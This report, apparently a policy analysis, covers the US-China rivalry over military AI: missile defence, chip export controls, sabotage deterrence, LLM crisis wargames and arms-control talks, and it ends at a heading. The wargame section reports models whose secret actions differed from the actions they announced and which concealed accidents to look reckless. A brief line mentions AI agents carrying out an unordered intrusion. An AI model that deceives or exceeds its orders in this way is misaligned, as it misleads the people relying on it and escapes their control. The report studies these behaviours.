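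On 27 January 2025, Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. Earlier presidents had presented missile defence mainly as protection against small arsenals such as North Korea's. Trump's order covered attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which plainly includes China and Russia. His stated purpose was to protect American citizens and infrastructure and to make sure the United States could always retaliate.

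A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied in May that the plan had strong offensive implications and would increase the risk of an arms race in space. Critics of earlier missile defences had the same worry, because a shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike.

The table shows this with invented numbers. The American shield can stop up to 50 warheads, and China wants at least 10 of its own to get through after it has absorbed a first strike.

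| Chinese warheads | Share destroyed in a first strike | Survivors | Warheads that get through the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 20 | 0 |
| 600 | 90% | 60 | 10 |
| 600 | 95% | 30 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 95% | 60 | 10 |

Without a shield, China would need 100 warheads for 10 to survive a strike that destroyed 90 percent of them and reach their targets. With the shield, it needs 600. If AI then helps American sensors find a few more launchers, raising the share destroyed to 95 percent, the number doubles to 1,200. Qi Haotian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes the fear that better reconnaissance could tempt the stronger side to try to disarm the weaker one, and that the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

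An American official who sees 1,200 Chinese warheads cannot tell why China built them. They may be meant to preserve China's ability to retaliate, but a force of that size could also make Washington afraid to intervene if China attacked Taiwan.

Real arsenals match the table only loosely. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has roughly 3,700. Golden Dome is mostly a plan. The 44 long-range US interceptors already in Alaska and California would stop far fewer than 50 warheads, because crews would fire several interceptors at each warhead.

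Golden Dome cannot have caused China's build-up, because researchers found China's large new missile silo fields in satellite images in 2021, more than three years before Trump's order. Earlier American programmes might have. Henrik Stålhane Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan argued in the journal *International Security* in 2023 that China was expanding its arsenal mainly because changes in American strategy and weapons had made its deterrent less secure. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gives more weight to politics. He argues that Chinese leaders came to believe a larger arsenal would make Washington accept China's rise, even though they had no precise military use for it.

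China officially says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, but this doesn't rule out a buildup, because a growing threat would raise the minimum. In July 2026, China tested a long-range missile over the Pacific, only its third such test since the 1980s. Perry World House thinks the test highlighted the uncertainty about China's motives.

China's nuclear build-up has already affected American policy. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House names two main obstacles to extending it: the war in Ukraine, and American concern that the US arsenal might be too small now that China, which was not a party to the treaty, is expanding its own.

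### Chips: security or containment?

Both countries need advanced chips to train and run AI. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration placed broad limits on selling them to China, saying that the Chinese military would use them to develop weapons. Three weeks earlier, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that in certain technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

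Many Chinese observers regard the controls as containment. Xiao Qian's reply to Sisson describes the Chinese view that Washington wants to hold back China's AI development, preserve American hegemony and deny China its legitimate right to technological progress. Given what Sullivan said, this is not simply a misreading of American intentions. The same chip can train a targeting system or a medical chatbot, so a rule that slows China's armed forces will also slow its economy, whichever effect Washington intended.

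The United States has both tightened and relaxed its export controls on chips. In November 2023, it extended the licence requirement to foreign offices of companies headquartered in China. In January 2026, it relaxed the rules for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Sellers had to meet strict conditions, including independent testing in the United States. On 31 May, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

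The January concession does not seem to have reassured Beijing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, AsiaOne reported. By Kydd's reasoning, the concession was a weak signal because the H200 is a second-tier chip, and a government determined to contain China could still sell some.

Washington tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who uses their chips. Sellers also need further licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they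 were not allowed to buy.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

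The timing made it easy to see the rule as hostile. Trump left that day on a trip that was to include a meeting with Xi, and Xiao had warned in September against new technology restrictions just before talks. But the rule also had a domestic trigger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Members of Congress were already demanding tougher controls.

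Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Lutnick did, his restraint probably did not reassure Beijing, which would not have known about it and saw only the rule that followed.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, fears a "cycle of escalation" and lists several disputes over AI besides the one about chips. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models by training on their output, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using technology as a political tool and punishing companies on fabricated grounds. A Chinese security database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude,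 a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba barred its staff from using the model.

### Would rivals sabotage each other's AI?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such rivalry could end in sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the AI company Scale AI when the paper was published. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

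"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The first state to build it might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would try to stop the project. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage of the training, then move on to cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. These attacks would be much easier to carry out than to prevent, so a state that expected them would see little point in making a bid for dominance.

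Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they propose that states tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, build large data centres away from cities, and give each other some way to check what goes on inside them.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act beforehand, based on a guess about what a rival's software will become.

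Suppose a government would suffer 100 units of harm if a rival's bid for dominance succeeded. Sabotage would reliably stop the bid but bring 10 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade. On average, the government gains by sabotaging any project it thinks has more than a 10 percent chance of being such a bid. A government that puts the chance at 15 percent will attack, and even if its estimates are accurate, about 85 of every 100 projects it attacks will have been harmless. One that puts the chance at 5 percent will leave the same projects alone. If a government believes its survival is at stake and counts the harm from a successful bid as 1,000 units, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

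Critics can fairly say that such a system rewards suspicion, because the most distrustful government has the strongest reason to strike. A strike then gives the victim good reason to be distrustful too. A state that fears sabotage will also guard its data centres and hide its work, which looks to a rival like preparation for a bid. When a training run crashes for ordinary reasons, the state's engineers may suspect an attack. They might also blame a foreign government for an intrusion nobody ordered, like the one OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026.

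The argument has a reasonable defence. States may think this way whether or not anyone writes it down, and inspections could lower their estimates while credible retaliation raised the cost of attacking. In the example, raising that cost from 10 to 30 units lifts the threshold from 10 to 30 percent. But recent experience with prevention is discouraging. Perry World House observes that, by November 2026, American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to bargain away its nuclear programme had not succeeded, and those facilities are easier to identify than dangerous software.

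### Which steps answered the rival?

A step belongs in a spiral if the rival's conduct helped cause it and it then made the rival more afraid. Judging by official complaints, most of the steps since 2014 did make the rival more afraid. It is harder to show that the rival's conduct helped cause them, because nearly every step also had other causes.

| Step | Evidence that it answered the rival | Other causes |
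|---|---|---|
| Third Offset, 2014 | Hagel and Work both named China and Russia | Tight budgets; new technology in private firms |
| "Intelligentized" warfare, 2017 | PLA scholars studied the Third Offset closely | A computer's victory at the board game Go in 2016; Chinese AI research since the 1980s |
| Replicator, 2023 | Hicks named China's advantage in mass | Success of cheap drones in Ukraine |
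| Beijing parade, 2025 | Displays of strength as deterrence | A national anniversary; prestige at home |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Talk of a race with unnamed adversaries | Rapid progress at American AI companies |
| Golden Dome, 2025 | Explicitly covers attacks by peers | A campaign promise; the appeal of a shield at home |
| Chinese nuclear build-up | Fear for the ability to retaliate | Status; political leverage |
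| Chip rule, November 2026 | Aimed at Chinese use of rented chips | The Megaspeed scandal; pressure from Congress |

The best evidence of action and reaction comes from the start, when, as Kania shows, Chinese strategists read about the US Third Offset strategy and adapted their plans. Even then, she gives separate weight to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go. The PLA's Joint Staff Department cited that match as proof of what AI could do for command.

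The war in Ukraine is the most important outside cause of the later steps. In July 2025, when Hegseth ordered American forces to buy cheap drones in large numbers, he noted that drones had caused most of that year's casualties there. Even if the United States and China had trusted each other, the war would probably have led both to buy more drones, though perhaps not as many or as urgently.

Officials' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives. American officials and Chinese generals who want more money for their programs have good reason to mention the other country. Hegseth's silence about China in January 2026 may reflect diplomacy before a year of summits more than his real concerns.

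A country can also understand a rival's intentions correctly and still respond with a military step of its own. American planners were right that China was building weapons to keep them away from its coast, and the PLA was right that the Third Offset was directed at China. Qi thinks the competition in military AI is "not simply" a security dilemma, because each country wants to use the technology to change the balance in its own favour. He expects this competition to do more damage than a security dilemma would, and sees a danger that either country could lose its security even if it won the race.

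Even a step taken mainly for domestic reasons can feed a spiral of mistrust. Officials in Beijing could read about Megaspeed in the newspapers, but Jervis would still expect them to see the chip rule as part of a plan. Chinese ministries described the rule as another abuse of export controls to hold China back.

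## Do people and AI systems overreact in simulated crises?

In a wargame, players work through an invented crisis, which researchers can repeat with one detail changed. But researchers can't rerun the real past decade without the war in Ukraine or the Megaspeed scandal to see whether the United States and China would have armed themselves in the same way. They have run wargames with military officers and, more recently, with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

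Three claims about these models need separate evidence: that they escalate crises, that they misread an opponent's intentions, and that their advice changes what human leaders do. A model can escalate even when it has judged its opponent's aims correctly, and leaders can ignore bad advice from a model.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew could explain such a difference.

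He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia is in a territorial dispute with an American ally. Katunia fires a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams read that the missile had destroyed a Predator drone, while the other three read that it had destroyed a crewed plane and killed all four people on board.

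| What the team recommended or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes in retaliation | 0 | 3 |
| A wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone still responded. One moved later flights further from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions and planned to send fighter jets with the next drones.

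There were only seven games, but chance is unlikely to explain such a clean split. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed-plane group only 1 time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also reports that a survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

The games had no opposing team, so they could not show whether restraint would have encouraged Katunia to shoot down more drones. Every team knew who had fired, so the games tested how people respond to a loss, not how they interpret an ambiguous act. A stronger response to four deaths is not necessarily an overreaction. In the collision between the drone boat and the frigate, the uncrewed vessel caused the deaths, so the frigate's government would have had to deal with the loss of two sailors.

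Real decisions have sometimes followed the same pattern. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that there had been "nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

Drones may still make a rivalry more dangerous overall. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports Lin-Greenberg's warning that leaders may start more confrontations when they don't have to risk their own people. Suppose losing a crewed plane leads to strikes 90% of the time, and losing a drone 10% of the time. A country that loses one crewed plane a year can expect 0.9 rounds of strikes a year. If it switches to drones, takes more risks with them and loses ten a year, it can expect one round of strikes a year.

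### Human players facing AI

Remotely piloted drones leave the decisions to people, but a RAND wargame for the 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This was one exploratory game, so it shows that machine speed can cause escalation but not how often it would.

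Giving a machine more control can signal resolve because it makes backing down harder. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) studied an extreme case, a threat to use nuclear weapons through an automated launch system, in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the British public. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) says their work shows that such threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But with less control, officers might no longer be able to overrule the machine in a false alarm like the one in June 1980. The experiments tested whether people believe such threats, but not whether they overreact to them.

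It is less clear whether people treat a rival differently because it uses AI. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) examined how AI affects military decisions. At the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Lin-Greenberg presented survey experiments in which American national security practitioners responded to an international crisis. According to Cato's summary, their decisions changed significantly when their own forces used AI, and also when the rival's forces did.

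*Algorithmic Stability* reports a different result. It describes crisis games run in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI, but this had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, whatever the rival's level of AI.

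The two results may be compatible. An officer may care whether AI carried out a particular attack or supplied particular intelligence, but think little about how advanced the rival's AI is in general. A modest effect can also go unnoticed in a series of games, because each game yields only one overall strategy.

### How readily models escalate

The first well-known studies of language models in simulated crises appeared in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China scenario to models and to 107 national security experts. The models' choices had much in common with the experts', but could be more aggressive and shifted when the researchers changed details. Developers have since replaced the models in both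 studies several times.

Payne tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose its real one, which could be different. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. For scoring, Payne gave each action a value that the models could not see. All-out conventional war was worth 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

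In 95 percent of the games, at least one player chose an action rated 450 or higher. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but two of the actions above 450 are only threats, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the game imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving ground, even when losing.

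Models were much more restrained in another test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models for advice on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, but each recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent.

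These recommendations varied with the country receiving the advice. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose one of the two nuclear options in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because some of the difference may be sensible given the countries' different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the share of answers choosing a nuclear option by 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM.

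The language a model reasons in can matter far more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the history of a contest between two fictional countries and asked them to choose the last move. The country they advised had armed its nuclear weapons, while its opponent had none and could not retaliate. Each model faced three situations in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times each.

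| Model and situation | Launched in English | Launched in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100% | 97% |

To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When Sonnet was already winning, it launched 93 percent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to use Japanese. In Japanese it often mentioned civilian deaths and moral duty, although neither was in the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in most cases whatever the language. Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts, which might have affected the Claude results, but Gemini Pro 3.1 showed the same shift.

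The study did not include Chinese or Russian, so it does not show how a model would advise the Chinese or Russian government in its own language. But two governments that consult the same model in different languages could receive different advice about the same crisis.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the test.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
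|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long game with no deadline | An action worth 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | An action worth 450 or more in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, with no score to win | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One final move, with no possible retaliation | A launch in 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and single answers in another. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had independently carried only a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would have contained at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the situations themselves.

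There is good evidence that models will escalate in some simulated crises, even to nuclear use. It is less clear whether they overreact, because none of the three 2026 studies put people through the same test. A human team that had to win by a deadline might also have escalated.

### How well models judged their opponents

Of these studies, only Payne's directly compared what models expected an opponent to do with what the opponent did. The errors below are in points on his scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

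| Model | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error | Overall tendency | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 | 6 points too high | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 | 55 points too high | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 | 43 points too low | 11% |

Only Gemini clearly tended to overestimate its opponent's aggression. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, and GPT-5.2 usually underestimated its opponent's aggression. These results don't support a general claim that models overestimate hostility.

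The scale also makes some forecasts look better than they were. It assigns 50 points to border incursions and 100 to all-out conventional war, so a forecast of incursions still counts as within 50 points when all-out war follows, though it would be a poor forecast in a real crisis.

The most damaging errors came from underestimating an opponent whose situation had changed. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and often did less than it had threatened. On turn 19, Gemini treated GPT-5.2's latest nuclear threat as a bluff and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2, which was losing and almost out of time, chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and a random accident escalated them to all-out nuclear war. Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973 by relying on their assumptions about when Egypt would be ready to fight.

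GPT-5.2 also mistook deliberate acts for errors. At the higher levels of violence, Claude usually did more than it had announced, and its private explanations presented this as strategy. GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had "poor self-calibration", as though it could not control its own escalation. Payne sees this as projection: GPT-5.2 valued consistency and assumed that its opponent did too. (The explanations are only suggestive, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.)

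The game's accidents produced the opposite error. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident. The prompts suggested that this player might want to tell the other side, but no model did. Some planned to benefit from looking reckless. The opposing players treated the accidents as deliberate, as a government might treat a software fault in a rival's drone boat.

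Payne points out that the models, like the officials Jervis described, blamed their rival's character. He illustrates this with quotations but does not report how often it happened. Opponents were also often right to be suspicious. When Claude chose an action worth between 200 and 500 points, 70 percent of the time it went further than it had announced, and the accident rate was between 5 and 15 percent. If accidents explain 10 of every 70 such cases, an opponent who always assumed that Claude went further deliberately would be right six times in seven. By Fearon's argument, an opponent might not have believed a claim that it was an accident.

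### When each side believes the other's threats

Payne found that high credibility on both sides sometimes sped conflict up, even though credible threats are supposed to make deterrence work better. He calls a player credible when its actions match its words. Credibility differs from trust, because a player can fully believe an opponent's threats and still expect it to exploit any restraint.

His evidence is the three games in which models played copies of themselves. The two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, took their first nuclear step on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. The copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but they played all 40 turns and never went further than saying they were considering nuclear weapons. The copies of Gemini rated each other as having little credibility and took their first nuclear step on turn 1.

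The pair with the least credibility was the quickest to take a nuclear step, and the two pairs with high credibility behaved in opposite ways. The Claude and GPT-5.2 games also used different scenarios. These three games show that credible threats don't guarantee calm, but they can't show that credibility caused the faster escalation.

It may matter more what a player is credible about. In games without a deadline, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and took advantage of its restraint, so it would have been right to expect that. It lost all four of its games against other models.

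### What the instructions put into the games

Some of the suspicion in Payne's games came from the briefings. The briefing for the model leading one state described the rival leader as hard to predict, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. The other model's briefing described its rival as an imperialist power determined to keep its global dominance. When GPT-5.2 called Gemini's leadership erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, it was largely repeating its briefing.

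The models kept their distinctive styles when they changed sides, so the briefings do not explain the differences between them. The briefings may well explain why all three were so suspicious. One scenario even included the statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", so an attack in that scenario does not show that the model misread the situation.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The player that chose the more violent action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths carried no penalty. Touchent told models in the prompt that their leaders expected them to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory without risk. He designed the game this way to see which models would hold back anyway, so his launch rates are not estimates of what a model would advise a real government.

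Jensen and colleagues did not use scores, but their fixed list of answers left out private messages to the rival and requests for more information, which a careful adviser might suggest after an ambiguous incident. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of their answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled one of the original options with conditions attached.

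Another problem is that the models' training data include a great deal of writing on nuclear strategy. Payne based his list of actions on the "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman Kahn, and he found that the models reasoned much as Kahn and Jervis described. But they may have done so simply because their training data included these theories, so the result is weak evidence that the theories describe how human leaders behave.

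Results can also change from one attempt to the next. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne ran only 21 games, which makes it harder than in a larger study to tell a model's stable habits from this kind of variation. Developers have since released newer models, which may play differently.

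These problems matter in practice because some organisations already use models to play the enemy. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which NATO defence attachés took part and an AI system simulated a rival state's decisions. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that armed forces need AI in their wargames but must calibrate the AI players through repeated, controlled games. Otherwise, officers who practise against an overly aggressive model could come to expect the same aggression from a real rival.

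### Do leaders follow the advice?

The claim that models' advice changes what human leaders do has the least evidence. The closest experiments are two large crisis simulations that a researcher named Whyte ran with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some had it as a decision aid, and some faced a crisis in which AI had the authority to make decisions. According to Virginia Commonwealth University, when AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much like people in an ordinary crisis.

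This suggests that unfamiliar AI can make people more cautious. It does not show what happens when an AI aid recommends a nuclear threat and a human adviser recommends waiting. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification experiment does not show this either, and it tested members of the public, not leaders.

Researchers could test the claim with an exercise like the one in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran it four times, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the United States and recommend a response. In a new version, half the groups could receive a language model's assessment and the other half a human analyst's, with everything else the same.

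The result would show how much the models' own tendencies matter. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of crises and human advisers recommend one in 10 percent. If leaders follow the model in 10 percent of crises and their human advisers in the rest, they will make nuclear threats in 11 percent of crises. If they follow the model in half of crises, they will make them in 15 percent.

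## What have the United States and China agreed and failed to agree on military AI?

The United States and China have both proposed limits on how far their leaders and commanders rely on AI in a crisis, but they have agreed on very little. In November 2024, both governments published the same commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Two months later, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding about military decisions, but China's account of the same meeting does not include it.

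### Competing proposals, 2021 to 2023

China issued its position paper on military AI in December 2021, at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. China asked countries, above all the major powers, to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The paper did not define human control or propose a way to verify compliance.

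In July 2022, China told the same forum that the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable had five characteristics: they are lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what people expected of them. If a weapon must have all five, almost any weapon with an off switch falls outside the definition, even one that chooses its own targets.

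The United States announced its own proposal, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, on 16 February 2023. Countries that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, to train operators not to trust them too readily, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

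The first version of the State Department's declaration also called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. The department dropped that passage before reissuing the declaration in November 2023. A year later, Washington and Beijing published the same commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, the only military question on which they have done so.

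The United States made its announcement at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's Call to Action, which committed them to little more than further discussion. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, told the meeting that countries should oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI, and should work through the United Nations.

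### Geneva, May 2024

At their meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that they were about to promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such promise.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. China's announcement also listed officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet, but nobody from either country's defence ministry. The group could discuss the general risks of AI, but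 it was poorly placed to settle how armed forces would use it.

Both governments called the talks constructive, but they published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had supported the United Nations as the main channel for global rules.

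After the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing that August, the Chinese account of his meetings mentioned a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". No second round had taken place when Biden left office five months later. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since the Geneva meeting. Mutual suspicion, chip controls and the American election are all possible reasons for the gap.

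Talks on nuclear weapons also broke down. American and Chinese arms-control officials held a rare meeting in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it had suspended discussions about another round because of continued US arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's example by refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. Coming two months after the Geneva meeting, the suspension closed the official forum best suited to discussing AI in nuclear command.

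### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, along with a promise to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear commitment for themselves. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match it, and China did so six months later.

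The commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps that lead up to it. AI could still report incoming missiles, judge how likely an attack was and rank the possible responses. In June 1980, a faulty chip led Strategic Air Command to send bomber crews to their aircraft, even though people made every decision there. The passage that the State Department dropped in 2023 also covered actions that inform decisions about nuclear weapons.

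Both countries also gave up little by making the statement. There is no public evidence that either planned to let a machine order a nuclear strike, so by Kydd's reasoning the promise reveals little about their intentions. The statement does give later negotiators a text that both governments have accepted. In December 2024, the US Congress wrote a similar principle into a defence law, so the US commitment no longer depended only on Biden's word.

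### Seoul, New York and A Coruña

Outside their bilateral talks, the two countries have had several chances to support the same document on military AI. They have rarely done so.

| Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
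| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Voted for | Voted for |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, late 2025 | Voted against | Did not vote for |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Seoul document went further than the one from The Hague. It dealt with risk assessments, human control and confidence-building measures, and about 60 countries endorsed it. China sent a representative to the summit but did not endorse the document.

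Three months later, China voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect countries' views. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. China may have preferred the UN as a forum, since Tan had called in The Hague for countries to work through it. The resolution also asked less of its supporters than the Seoul document did.

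The American record changed more sharply. The United States supported UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025, under Trump, it joined Russia in voting against a new one. That autumn it also opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The resolution urged nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control, a principle close to the one Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. A government can accept a principle and still vote against a UN text about it, for example because it does not want other countries to supervise its nuclear forces.

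In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI. The United States and China, two of the countries with the most advanced military AI, did not endorse the list, although both had endorsed the REAIM process's first document.

### Beijing, May 2026

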